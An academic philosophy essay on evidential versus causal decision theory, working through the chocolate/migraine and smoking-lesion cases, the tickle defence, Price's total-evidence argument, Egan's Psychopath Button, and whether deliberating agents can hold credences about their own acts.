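David Lewis, although a causalist, accepted much of the tickle defence. In a 1981 passage that Huttegger quotes, he agreed that "a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent", at least if being rational includes knowing oneself. But he thought that decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may not know before they act how strong those beliefs and desires are. The agent whose introspection is only 90 per cent accurate has the second problem.

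Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice relies on idealisations. Under the causal theory, for instance, people must weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which they may also find too hard. Huttegger argues that if we want to compare the theories, we should compare their best versions and ask separately whether real people can follow them.

However, an agent may know about causes without knowing about herself, or the reverse. The migraine sufferer's doctors have told her that chocolate is harmless. That is enough for the causal rule to favour eating, by a margin of 1, however poorly she understands her own cravings. In this example, the evidential rule also requires sufficiently accurate introspection, and gives the wrong answer without it.

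Horwich defends the evidential theory on more general grounds. He believes that the two theories agree in normal circumstances, and rejects the causal theory partly because it is more complicated and because it separates what we ought to do from what we ought to hope for. His defence answers Lewis only if the theories also agree for people who know themselves imperfectly, as most people do. If the tickle defence can't show that they do, Horwich needs another argument, such as Price's argument that the agent's reasons for choosing are part of her evidence.

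### Influences that bypass desires and beliefs

S might affect how people weigh their reasons as well as what they crave. Suppose it makes them care less about future pain, so that among people with a craving, 90 per cent of those with S eat the chocolate and 70 per cent of those without S do. An agent who is certain that she has a craving would then have a credence in S of 0.83 given that she eats and 0.56 given that she abstains. The difference of 0.27 is above the threshold, so under the evidential rule she should abstain.

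Eells could reply that how much the agent cares about future pain is one of her desires and so belongs in R. This reply works only if she knows how much she cares, which is harder to notice than a craving. It would also fail if S affected something other than her beliefs and desires, such as how carefully she thinks before acting.

Armendt imagines an otherwise rational agent who believes that space aliens influence a random 1 per cent of her decisions, and that she can't detect this beforehand. So she never knows that a particular choice depends only on her beliefs and desires. Armendt thinks it would be absurd to conclude that decision theory doesn't apply to the 99 per cent of decisions she makes on her own.

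### Slips between decision and act

An agent's act may be evidence about the hidden cause even if her decision is not. Armendt discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of two prisoners who think very much alike. Each can inform on the other or stay silent. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both inform. A prisoner who knows his own beliefs and desires can regard his decision as no further evidence about the other's. But each thinks that he might slip and do the opposite of what he decided, and that when he slips, the other tends to slip too. Knowing his own mind doesn't remove this correlation, because slips don't come from his beliefs and desires, so the evidential rule may still favour staying silent.

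To rule out such cases, Eells's defence needs a condition that Armendt calls symmetric fallibility. In the chocolate case, the agent must think that, whether or not she has S, she is as likely to decide to abstain and then eat by mistake as to decide to eat and then abstain by mistake.

Eells and Elliott Sober defended a condition of this kind in 1986. They argued that applying decision theory to an agent's problem would have little point if she thought her act would match the correlation whatever she decided. In less extreme cases, they thought, the evidential theory gives worse advice only to the extent that the problem is unsuitable for decision theory. Armendt answered that slips can be asymmetric without making any act inevitable, and that a theory's failure on a problem still counts as a failure when decision theory applies to that problem only partly.

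A variation on the chocolate case supports Armendt. Suppose the agent knows that she has a craving and is sure that she will decide to eat. Among people who decide to eat, everyone with S does so, but one in a hundred without S absent-mindedly leaves the chocolate on the table. People in this case almost always do what they decide to do, so decision theory clearly applies. Yet abstaining would prove that she doesn't have S, whereas if she eats, her credence in S is 0.796. The difference is more than six times the threshold, so she should abstain according to the evidential rule. Very rare slips can have this effect because she would abstain only by a slip, and Eells and Jeffrey both expect a rational agent to be nearly certain what she will do by the end of deliberation.

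An evidentialist could respond by evaluating decisions instead of acts, since nobody can decide to abstain absent-mindedly. This would deal with slips, but the agent would still need to know her own beliefs and desires.

### Do people know when they are acting to get good news?

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome but don't cause it. They asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water. After this first attempt, according to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, the experimenters told the students that some people are born with a heart condition that shortens their lives, and that tolerance of cold water after exercise shows who has it. They told some students that the condition increases tolerance and others that it reduces tolerance. The students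 then rode an exercise bike for a minute and tried the water again.

Participants' tolerance for cold water tended to change in whichever direction they had heard was a sign of a long life, although keeping an arm in cold water can't improve anyone's heart. According to a 1993 release from the Stanford University News Service, most participants denied consciously trying to change their tolerance. The few who admitted it were less confident in the diagnosis.

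This last result is what the tickle defence would predict. Someone who realises that she kept her arm in the water because she wanted a good result has less reason to trust that result. But most participants apparently didn't realise this, which counts against assuming that people generally know why they act. The evidence is limited because the sample was small, some participants may have known their motive but not wanted to say so, and those who already doubted the diagnosis may have found it easier to admit it.

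Huttegger borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that people can know their own beliefs unconsciously. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that the participants could shift away from their natural tolerance only if something in them had registered it. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, is wary of such explanations and argues that wanting something to be true can bias people's beliefs without their intending to deceive themselves. On either account, unconscious knowledge helps the tickle defence only if it affects what the person concludes from her act, and in most of these participants it apparently did not.

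The experiment also doesn't show that people follow the evidential rule. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec propose that people get satisfaction from what their choices suggest about them as well as from the outcomes. If θ is a hidden trait, such as the condition of one's heart, and v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to discover it, then choosing x brings an extra benefit of

Σ v(θ) × P(θ | x) − Σ v(θ) × P(θ).

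Relief at good news is a real effect of the choice, so a causal agent who valued that relief enough might keep her arm in the water too, even though doing so looks like evidential reasoning.

Quattrone and Tversky ran a second experiment in which the act was more deliberate. They gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Under one theory, a student could take her own decision to vote as a sign that like-minded people would also vote. Students given that theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both.

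Later researchers extended the cold-water study using different tasks. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when doing so promised good news about their skin, but their ratings of their own effort suggested the opposite. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, proposed that people can deceive themselves in this way when a situation is vague enough for them to treat a deliberate action as something they merely observed. They tested the idea in four dot-tracking experiments. If they are right, the migraine sufferer has less room for self-deception than someone with an arm in cold water, because she can hardly doubt that she ate the chocolate on purpose. She could still be wrong about why she ate it, and the tickle defence also depends on her knowing why.

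## The reasons behind a choice as evidence

Most people who abstain from chocolate do so because they don't much want it. If the migraine sufferer abstained because she was following the evidential rule, she would want the chocolate but turn it down to avoid bad news about S. Price bases his defence of the evidential theory on this difference. He gave the argument in *Against causal decision theory* (1986) and again in his 1991 paper on agency, where he called it the best of several strong defences.

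### Price's argument

Dohrn sets out the steps in *Egan and Agents*. The sufferer's only reason to abstain is that abstaining would make S, and therefore a migraine, seem less likely. If she abstains for that reason, she belongs to the subclass of abstainers who would otherwise have eaten the chocolate.

Price then applies the principle of total evidence, under which anyone judging a probability must "take into account all the relevant evidence available". Figures from Papineau (1985) show why this matters. Suppose that 90 per cent of people with a streptococcal infection recover when they take penicillin, but only 10 per cent of those over 70 do. A doctor who knows that her patient is 75 should not put his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. Similarly, the sufferer should not simply take over the figure of 0.097 for S among abstainers, because it comes mainly from people who had no thought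 of avoiding bad news. She needs

P(S | abstain in order to avoid the news of S)

and not P(S | abstain).

These two probabilities may well differ. In the population, abstaining suggests that someone doesn't have S, because people without S are less likely to want chocolate. But the sufferer does want chocolate, and her wish to avoid the news gives what Price calls "an alternative causal explanation" of her abstaining, one that doesn't involve S. She therefore can't treat her abstaining as the usual sign that she doesn't have S.

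She doesn't know how common S is among people who abstain for her reason. Price concludes that she should leave the link between chocolate and S out of her decision, as she leaves out everything else she doesn't know. She does know that she will enjoy the chocolate if she eats it and miss that enjoyment if she abstains, whatever her reason for abstaining, so she should eat it.

Price's argument and the tickle defence require different kinds of self-knowledge. In the tickle defence, the agent notices a craving, and her credence in S rises to 0.794 whichever option she considers. In Price's argument, she learns nothing about S from her motive. She needs to know only that the news would be her reason for abstaining, even if she can't tell how strong her craving is. Most of the students in the cold-water experiment apparently didn't recognise such a motive in themselves, but they weren't deliberately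 following the evidential rule. Someone who has just worked through the calculation would find that motive hard to miss.

### When the frequency is unknown

Price's last step is the weakest. The sufferer may not know how common S is among people who abstain for her reason, but it doesn't follow that her abstaining is independent of S. A doctor who had never seen the recovery figures for people over 70 wouldn't conclude that penicillin makes no difference to them. She would probably start from the general figure and adjust it.

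Imagine a survey of 1,000 people who like chocolate, know all about S, and have considered abstaining purely to avoid the news. As in the general population, 300 of them have S. In the end 600 abstain for this reason, and the other 400 eat the chocolate after all. Here are two results that the survey might have:

| | Abstain for this reason | Of these, have S | Eat after all | Of these, have S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
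| Even result | 600 | 180 (0.3) | 400 | 120 (0.3) |
| Uneven result | 600 | 60 (0.1) | 400 | 240 (0.6) |

If the sufferer learns of the even result, her choice gives her no evidence about S. With the earlier values of 1 for chocolate and −10 for a migraine, eating is worth −2.4 and abstaining −3.4, so the evidential rule favours eating, as Price wants. If she learns of the uneven result, eating is worth −4.8 and abstaining −1.8, so the evidential rule favours abstaining. Chocolate is harmless in both cases, so the causal rule favours eating by 1 each time.

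Everyone in the survey has the same reason to abstain, but only 20 per cent of those with S act on it, compared with 77 per cent of those without. This difference could arise if S made people care less about future pain. The shared reason explains why the 600 abstained, but not why the other 400 didn't act on it, and S may be part of that explanation. So an explanation of someone's choice can leave S out even though S affected the choice.

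The sufferer hasn't seen any survey. Let q be her credence that the uneven result is true of people like her, and suppose the only alternative is the even result. Eating then raises her credence in S by 0.5 × q. Eating has the higher expected value only if this increase is below 0.125, so q must be below 0.25. If a migraine were worth −100, q would have to be below 0.025. She therefore needs a positive reason to think that S has little influence on who acts on this motive.

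Price might reply that, for all she knows, S is more common among people who abstain for her reason than among those who eat after all. If she thought this as likely as the reverse, and the differences were equally large, the two possibilities would cancel out and she should eat. This is a better argument than saying that the frequency is unknown. However, she already knows that S makes people more likely to eat chocolate. Unless she has a reason to think this influence disappears or reverses among people with her motive, she should expect at least some of it to remain.

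### Can Price rule out the uneven result?

Price discusses the claim, which Dohrn labels CORR, that eating is positively correlated with already having S, whatever the sufferer's reasons for eating or abstaining. Price denies that the sufferer can rely on CORR while she is really deciding. To see herself as making a choice, she must think that whether she eats is up to her and that her decision will depend on her beliefs and desires in the usual way.

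But she can believe both of these things and still believe the uneven result. In that survey, 60 people with S abstained and 160 people without it ate the chocolate, so S didn't determine what anyone did. Each person may have decided from their beliefs and desires, and S may have affected how much some of them minded a future migraine. Price could say that the sufferer's evidence includes how much she minds it, but that would be a return to the tickle defence.

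The principle of total evidence also counts against Price. If the sufferer learned of the uneven result, she would have the figure he said she lacked, for people with exactly her motive. She could set it aside only if something about deliberation entitled her to ignore evidence about her own act, which would need a separate argument.

In a forum discussion called *The Smoking Lesion*, one participant raises a similar problem about a hidden lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. The participant asks whether smoking would still be a good idea if smoking and cancer were correlated even among people who knew about the lesion. Another participant replies that if the correlation were perfect, people with the lesion could not have decided otherwise, and that someone might be the first to try the evidential rule and so break the correlation. Neither reply addresses the uneven result, in which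 the correlation is far from perfect and people have already considered abstaining for the evidential reason.

The uneven result would also be a problem for some attempts to explain causation through deliberation. Fernandes's *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* matches causes with the evidence an agent relies on when she chooses one thing as a means to another. In the imagined survey, deciding to abstain in order to be free of S is good evidence of being free of S, but abstaining does not remove S. An account like this therefore needs to restrict which decisions count.

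### Which group does the agent belong to?

The sufferer belongs to many groups at once, and the frequencies differ between them. Dohrn, citing a 2012 paper by Arif Ahmed and Price, says that her reasons place her in a subclass of the population. That paper replied to the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who had used a betting example to argue that followers of the evidential rule can do predictably worse than followers of the causal rule.

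In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz describes an example in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before the agent chooses a team, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will win, betting on the Red Sox would gain her $2 and betting on the Yankees $1. If she hears that it will lose, betting on the Red Sox would cost her $1 and betting on the Yankees $2. The evidential rule therefore always favours the Red Sox. Yet over many games, Yankees bettors gain an average of 70 cents per bet, while Red Sox bettors lose 70 cents.

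According to Schwarz, Ahmed later replied that an agent should consider only what she can foresee from her own evidence. Once she knows that her bet will win, she belongs with the winners, and among the winners those who bet on the Red Sox do better. Price applies the same kind of reasoning to the sufferer's motive. Schwarz would instead group people by the facts outside their control. In the chocolate case, he would compare people with S to one another and people without S to one another. Eating is better by 1 in each group, whatever anyone's motive. He admits that he can't justify his grouping without assuming something that Ahmed would reject, and thinks Ahmed has the same difficulty.

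Price can reasonably group people by what the agent knows, because he is asking what the evidential rule recommends, and that rule uses her evidence. But he cannot choose what that evidence is, and abstaining may still be good news within the smallest group she knows she belongs to.

A forum essay, *What’s Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, distinguishes not smoking from deciding not to smoke in order to avoid cancer. It compares this to a die roll. Learning that the roll was even raises the probability of a four from 1/6 to 1/3, but learning that it was a two, which is also even, rules out a four. Similarly, not smoking may be good news in general, but deciding not to smoke in order to avoid cancer is "neutral news". The essay takes the lesion story to imply that people who enjoy smoking but give it up get cancer as often as lifelong smokers. The evidential rule then gives the right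 answer, but only because the essay assumes the frequency that the sufferer doesn't know.

The essay also argues that this reasoning doesn't support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because an accurate predictor is reliable whatever the agent's reasons. Dohrn similarly argues that abstainers have various motives, but anyone who takes only one box presumably does so because it is good news about the money. An agent who takes one box for that reason is a typical one-boxer, so the predictor's record with one-boxers applies to her too. If the uneven result were true, S would be linked to the choices of people with the sufferer's motive in much the same way, though less reliably.

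### Dohrn's equal credences

Dohrn proposes to change how the evidential rule uses the agent's credences, whether or not Price is right about them. If the sufferer has S, she gives too much credence to being free of it when she imagines abstaining, which makes abstaining look better than it is. If she doesn't have S, she gives too much credence to having it when she imagines eating, which makes eating look worse than it is. She doesn't know which mistake she is making, but she knows that she either has S or doesn't, whatever she chooses, so the difference she expects between her options isn't real.

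Dohrn's solution is for her to use "fictive" credences in S, which she sets equal for both options and adopts only for this decision. In his example, S always leads to a migraine, nobody without S gets one, and a migraine is worth −100. The sufferer's credence in S is 0.9 if she eats and 0.2 if she abstains, so the ordinary evidential values are

V(eat) = (0.9 × −99) + (0.1 × 1) = −89
V(abstain) = 0.2 × −100 = −20

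Dohrn replaces both credences with their average, 0.55:

V(eat) = (0.55 × −99) + (0.45 × 1) = −54
V(abstain) = 0.55 × −100 = −55

Eating is now better by 1. Any credence, not just the average, would give the same difference if she used it for both options.

This gets the right answer, but it doesn't show that the original evidential rule was adequate. Price wants the agent's actual credences to lead her to eat the chocolate, whereas Dohrn asks her to replace them. Dohrn applies the change only to features that are causally independent of her act, so she still needs to know what causes what. If chocolate triggered S, for example, she would have to keep her original credences. He thinks the change fits the spirit of the evidential theory, but accepts that it borrows from the causal theory.

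### The Psychopath Button

Dohrn's main complaint about Price concerns an example that the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007 as an objection to causal decision theory. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He thinks he probably isn't a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

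Dohrn gives a value of 20 to the outcome in which the psychopaths die and Paul survives, −100 to the outcome in which Paul dies too, and 0 to the outcome in which nobody dies. (He also gives Paul a dislike of being a psychopath, which we can leave out.) Suppose Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but would be 0.9 if he pressed. The causal rule uses the lower figure and the evidential rule the higher one:

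U(press) = (0.95 × 20) + (0.05 × −100) = 14
V(press) = (0.1 × 20) + (0.9 × −100) = −88

Not pressing is worth 0 under both rules, so Paul should press under the causal rule but not under the evidential rule. Egan thinks it would be irrational to press, and when Dohrn informally asked philosophers with no training in decision theory, most of them agreed. The example works only if Paul's initial credence is below 1/6, because otherwise the causal rule doesn't favour pressing. Dohrn's own calculation uses 0.25, so Paul should not press under the causal rule either.

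By Price's reasoning, if Paul holds back to avoid the news that he is a psychopath, he belongs to a special subclass of people who don't press the button, and he doesn't know how common psychopaths are in that subclass. If he ignores the whole connection between pressing and being a psychopath, as the migraine sufferer is supposed to ignore the connection between chocolate and S, he loses his reason not to press. Dohrn thinks this shows that Price's argument goes too far.

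He suggests a narrower version. Price has shown at most that Paul doesn't know the probability that he is a psychopath if he holds back for this reason. Paul can still use the probability of 0.9 that he is a psychopath if he presses. He also knows that the button won't kill him if he doesn't press it, whatever his motive, so the unknown probability doesn't matter. But abstaining doesn't protect the migraine sufferer from a migraine, so the value of abstaining still depends on how likely she is to have S.

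The narrower version gives the intuitive answer about the button, but makes the chocolate case harder for Price. If the sufferer can use 0.632 as the frequency of S among people who eat chocolate, the evidential rule favours eating only if the frequency of S among people who abstain for her reason is above about 0.51. Even the population frequency of 0.3 would be too low.

Price could reply that someone who eats the chocolate after thinking this through is no more typical of eaters than she would be of abstainers. No known frequency would then apply to her, whichever option she chose, and Price could try to argue that her credence in S should be the same for both. But Paul would also be unusual if he pressed the button after careful thought, so he could no longer rely on the 0.9. If his credence that he is a psychopath stayed at 0.05 whichever option he considered, the evidential rule would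 also tell him to press. Price's defence would then protect the evidential theory from the chocolate objection but expose it to Egan's objection to the causal theory.

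## Whether a deliberating agent can have credences about her own act

Price needs a reason why the migraine sufferer may disregard the evidence about S that her own choice provides. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi might supply one. They held that while an agent is deciding whether to do something, she should have no credence about whether she will do it. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". In the chocolate case, 38 per cent of people eat chocolate, so a stranger might have a credence of 0.38 that the sufferer will eat some. She could have had the same credence yesterday about today's choice. But on this view, she should have no credence about it while she is making up her mind.

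The no-credence view holds that an agent can't have credences about her own act while she is deliberating. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes this view from the milder claim that she can't be certain what she will choose while she is still choosing. Jeffrey accepted the milder claim, but his original evidential theory requires an agent to have credences in her options.

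### Bets on one's own act

One way to measure a credence is to ask which bets a person would accept. If 45 cents is the most she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also the least she would sell it for, her credence in rain is 0.45.

Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for an agent's own acts. Suppose that abstaining is worth 4 more to the sufferer than eating, and that someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she eats. She would gain 5 by winning, which outweighs the 4 she gives up by eating, so she should take the bet and eat. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds, but she would gain only 2, so she should refuse it. Whether she should bet depends on how much she would gain, not on the ratio of price to prize, so no such ratio measures her credence.

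Rabinowicz replies that she should take the first bet only if she is sure that she will then eat, and betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it. A second version of the argument avoids this problem. The offer of a bet makes eating more attractive, so it changes how likely she is to eat, and an offer that changes a credence can't measure it. Rabinowicz accepts this, but concludes only that credences are not always betting rates. Hájek (2016) agrees in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so. It doesn't follow that he has no credence about falling asleep.

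Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would measure the credence without disturbing it. The sufferer agrees to a price for a ticket that pays 100 if she eats, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. If her credence in eating is 0.38, at a price of 30 she expects to gain 8 by buying and lose 8 by selling. At any price other than 38, she expects to lose on one side of the bet, so if she judges each option by the lowest expected value it might have, she will agree only to 38. Since she doesn't know which side she will be on, agreeing gives her no new motive to eat or abstain. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is rare, and that other rules for choosing under it would give different results.

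Levi used bets in another way. Suppose the sufferer prefers eating, and someone offers her a bet that she will eat. She can now eat or abstain, with or without the bet. As long as the price of the bet is no higher than the prize, taking it and eating is at least as good as anything else she can do, because eating guarantees that she wins. Her betting rate for eating is therefore 1. If that is also her credence, she is certain that she will eat. But Levi thought that an act is an option for her only if she hasn't ruled out doing it, so abstaining would no longer be an option. The same would happen to the worse options in every decision, so principles of rational choice would have nothing left to exclude.

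Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he shouldn't accelerate. Likewise, the sufferer may be willing to eat and bet on eating without being willing to make the bet by itself. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that if eating with the bet is one of her options, she must assume she will do both if she chooses to. He thinks a bet considered by itself belongs to a situation in which she isn't deliberating.

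Even if Levi is right about this, Hájek points out that an agent who is certain to choose rationally may not yet know which option is rational, and may be deliberating to find out. He also thinks people are sometimes able to do things they are certain they won't do, such as drinking a shot of petrol with dinner.

Levi accepts that an agent could have a credence in her act without contradicting herself, but thinks it would be a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no role in deliberation. Spohn similarly argued that an agent chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is. Rabinowicz thinks such credences can be useful, for example in deciding which options deserve much thought. But even if they were useless, agents could still have them.

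### Authority over one's own act

Price defends the no-credence view by arguing, in a passage that Hájek quotes, that a deliberating agent has a special authority about what she will do, which "trumps" anyone's prediction. Hájek argues instead that if anyone should lack a credence about what the agent will do, it is a stranger, because the agent can know everything the stranger knows about her and can also feel which way she is leaning.

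He also objects that on the no-credence view, her credence disappears when she starts deliberating and returns when she stops, even though starting to deliberate gives her no evidence against the figure of 0.38. Hájek adds that people seem to judge how likely they are to choose an option while they are still undecided. Someone choosing between two jobs may think she has become more likely to take one when the employer raises the salary by $10,000.

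In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) respond to Hájek, who had renamed the no-credence view the DARC thesis, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". They think that gaps in a person's credences are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now walking round the garden thinking about it. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75 per cent, but she hasn't yet reached a new figure. In their view, a deliberating agent is in a similar position, because she is revising her opinion about what she will do.

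This makes the gap less mysterious, but someone who could think faster, or do two things at once, might not have one. Liu and Price therefore offer a deeper argument, based on the philosopher Richard Moran's work. If someone asks me whether I believe it will rain, I normally answer by thinking about the weather, not by studying myself. Similarly, if the sufferer is still deciding when someone asks whether she will eat the chocolate, she answers by considering whether to eat it. Liu and Price imagine a guesthouse owner who asks a guest whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, the second question only repeats the first. Statistics about people like him don't answer either question, because he has to settle the matter by considering his reasons.

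Liu and Price think that much of the dispute is about words. They accept that an agent can keep a record of her earlier credence, and that she can have a credence that expresses a tentative decision. But they think that while she is deciding what to do, she can't have a credence about her act based on evidence about herself.

Moran's point plausibly describes how people settle what to do, but someone can have an opinion about what she will do without using it to settle anything. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer who lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls his thoughts. They tell him they plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them and predicts that he will go, but he hasn't decided to. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) goes further and argues that the usual objections to using such predictions in deliberation don't justify a complete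 ban.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, explains the agent's authority without denying that she has credences in her acts. As Liu and Price report, he follows David Velleman in treating an intention as a special kind of belief. If the sufferer decides to eat, she comes to believe that she will eat, and this belief helps cause her to eat. The belief is therefore evidence for its own truth, so she can be justified in holding it even if everything she previously knew about herself suggested that she would abstain.

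Joyce (2002, 2007) models a partly formed intention as a credence between 0 and 1 that the agent revises as she deliberates. He agrees with Levi that this credence gives her no reason to act, and he thinks it is always a mistake to argue "I will probably eat, so I should eat". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) leaves more room for doubt about whether an agent must keep her expectations about her own act out of her decision, even if using them means that she either predicts herself badly or acts against her preferences.

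Joyce's account doesn't remove the correlation with S, however. Let p be the sufferer's credence that she will eat. If she keeps the population figures as her conditional credences, her credence in S is

P(S) = 0.097 + 0.535p.

When p, her credence that she will eat, is 0.38, the equation gives 0.3. The result rises to 0.632 as she makes up her mind to eat and falls to 0.097 as she makes up her mind to abstain. Joyce gives her good grounds for setting p without relying on population statistics, but setting p this way doesn't change the 0.632 or the 0.097 in the equation.

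If her conditional credences in S given each act are fixed, her credence in S can stay at 0.3 whichever way she leans only if they are equal, as the independence claim requires. She would need a separate argument that they are equal, because her leaning towards chocolate may come from a craving caused by S. Joyce doesn't need to rule this out, because the causal rule favours eating by 1 whatever her credence in S is.

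### From a missing credence to independence

Even if Spohn and Levi are right that the sufferer has no credence that she will eat, it doesn't follow directly that eating is no evidence for her about S. The evidential rule uses only credences conditional on her acts, and Rabinowicz notes, as Spohn had, that an agent might have these without having any credence in the acts themselves. If the sufferer's conditional credences in S are still 0.632 and 0.097, she should still abstain under the evidential rule.

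A stronger argument uses the law of total probability. Her credence in S must be an average of her two conditional credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each act is:

P(S) = P(S | eat) × P(eat) + P(S | abstain) × [1 − P(eat)]

If the conditional credences differ, we can rearrange this to find her credence in eating:

P(eat) = [P(S) − P(S | abstain)] / [P(S | eat) − P(S | abstain)]
= (0.3 − 0.097) / (0.632 − 0.097)
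= 0.38

Rabinowicz gives this formula in a note and cites Spohn and Levi for the conclusion that the no-credence view extends to every event that is probabilistically dependent on what the agent is deciding. An agent with these three credences is committed to a credence of 0.38 in eating, even if she has never thought about it. To have no credence in eating, she must either make her conditional credences equal or have no definite credence in S. (She could also give up her conditional credences, but then she couldn't apply the evidential rule.)

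If she makes them equal, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, so it doesn't determine a credence in eating. This yields Price's independence claim. But the no-credence view doesn't explain why she should make them equal rather than give up her credence in S. All three figures come from the same population, and the figure for everyone is no better supported than the figures for eaters and abstainers.

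Giving up her credence in S would be strange. She knows that 30 per cent of people have S, and has no special reason to think she is unusual. Yet as soon as she started wondering whether to eat a chocolate, her credence in S could be anything from 0.097 to 0.632. Hájek makes a similar objection with the example of a twin who faces the same decision and will choose as he does. If he can't have a credence about his own choice, he can't have one about his twin's.

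Denying that agents have credences about their own acts also wouldn't help the evidentialist, because the sufferer would still have unequal conditional credences and should still abstain under the evidential rule. The causal rule favours eating whatever her credence in S is, so she could follow it without having a definite one. But in other decisions, which act the causal rule favours can depend on the credence. In the Psychopath Button example, suppose Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he presses and 0.04 given that he doesn't. If he has no credence in pressing, his credence that he is a psychopath could be anything between these figures. The causal rule favours pressing only if it is below 1/6, so the rule doesn't determine whether he should press.

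For this kind of reason, Hájek thinks that causal decision theory sometimes requires credences in acts. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, denies that the theory forces agents to predict what they will do. Joyce is right that Paul can apply the causal rule using only his overall credence that he is a psychopath. But if Paul also has the two conditional credences, any definite overall credence commits him to a credence in pressing.

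Rabinowicz points out a further problem with giving up only the credence in S. In the population, 80 per cent of people with S eat chocolate, as do 20 per cent of those without it. If the sufferer applies these figures to herself, and also keeps her credences in S given each act, then together the four figures fix her credence in eating at 0.38. She would therefore have to stop applying the 80 and 20 per cent figures to her present choice. She would also have to do this if she kept her credence of 0.3 in S and made her conditional credences equal, because

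(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.38.

Liu and Price accept that an agent who has no credence about her own act may also lack credences about things she links to it. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the no-credence view, he can't have a credence that she will be worried. Liu and Price reply that Miss Marple is in the same position if she thinks that a guilty butler would be likely to strike again. While she is reconsidering the butler's guilt, she has no settled credence about whether he will.

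That is reasonable for the wife's worry, because whether she worries depends on where Hájek decides to go. But if the sufferer's credence in S were unsettled for the same reason, her decision about chocolate would have to bear on whether she has S, and Price denies that it does. So Price must say that Hájek should keep unequal conditional credences about his wife's worry, but that the sufferer should make her conditional credences in S equal.

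The no-credence view can't explain this difference, because it treats both decisions alike. The frequencies can't explain it either, because they would be the same if chocolate triggered S. The obvious difference between the cases is that Hájek believes his choice would cause the worry, whereas the sufferer believes that eating chocolate doesn't cause S.

### Believing that one's choices have causes

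The sufferer's doctors have told her that S makes people want chocolate, and she knows that people who want chocolate tend to eat it. If she can't apply this to her present choice, it may seem that she has to forget it while she deliberates.

The sufferer can believe that S has influenced her desires and still see the decision as hers. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, compares falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. Someone who falls will hit the ground whatever she thinks or wants, but which way a hiker turns depends on her beliefs and desires. Schwarz says that decision theory requires no more control than this, and that the hiker can have it even if other people can predict what she will do.

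Rabinowicz suggests that defenders of the no-credence view could divide the mind into parts. The sufferer would have a credence that she will eat when she was thinking about what will happen, but the part of her mind that chooses wouldn't have access to it. He also quotes the philosopher Howard Sobel, who says that if someone interrupted our deliberation to ask what we would do, we would find that we already had an opinion. In a 2015 talk that Hájek describes, Price made the related suggestion that an agent may have credences about what she will choose, but that they are "muted", so they don't guide her decision.

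Hájek replies that muted credences are still credences. If the sufferer has a muted credence of 0.38 in eating, she can coherently have unequal conditional credences in S, so the argument from total probability no longer supports independence. She would eat the chocolate under the evidential rule only if Price muted the conditional credences too. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova describes the dispute as being about whether a deliberating agent may rationally take into account evidence about her likely act. On that description, Price needs to show that the agent may also ignore the evidence her act would give her about S.

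Rabinowicz asks why the mind would need to keep these credences away from a decision if they do no harm. An evidentialist could answer that they do harm in the chocolate case, because the sufferer would abstain for no good reason. But this answer assumes that abstaining is a mistake, which the evidentialist was supposed to show using the agent's evidence.

In 1996 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock suggested that it is a useful fiction for an agent to treat her own act as uncaused. An agent doesn't have to believe a fiction to use it, so the sufferer can go on believing that S influences what people eat while evaluating her options as if S had no influence on her present choice. Her credence in S is then 0.3 for either option, so she should eat.

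Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* argues that people ordinarily evaluate choices in much this way. In his example, Jack needs to get into town and can take a bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would advise him to hire it because doing so would mean he was rich. We consider what would follow from his choice, not what would have led to it, even though we know that choices have causes.

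A fiction of this kind avoids most of the problems with the no-credence view. The sufferer can have a credence of 0.38 in eating, and she doesn't have to become unsure how common S is. However, she no longer uses her actual credences to choose, so an evidentialist who accepts the fiction has changed the rule. Dohrn's "fictive" credences had the same difficulty.

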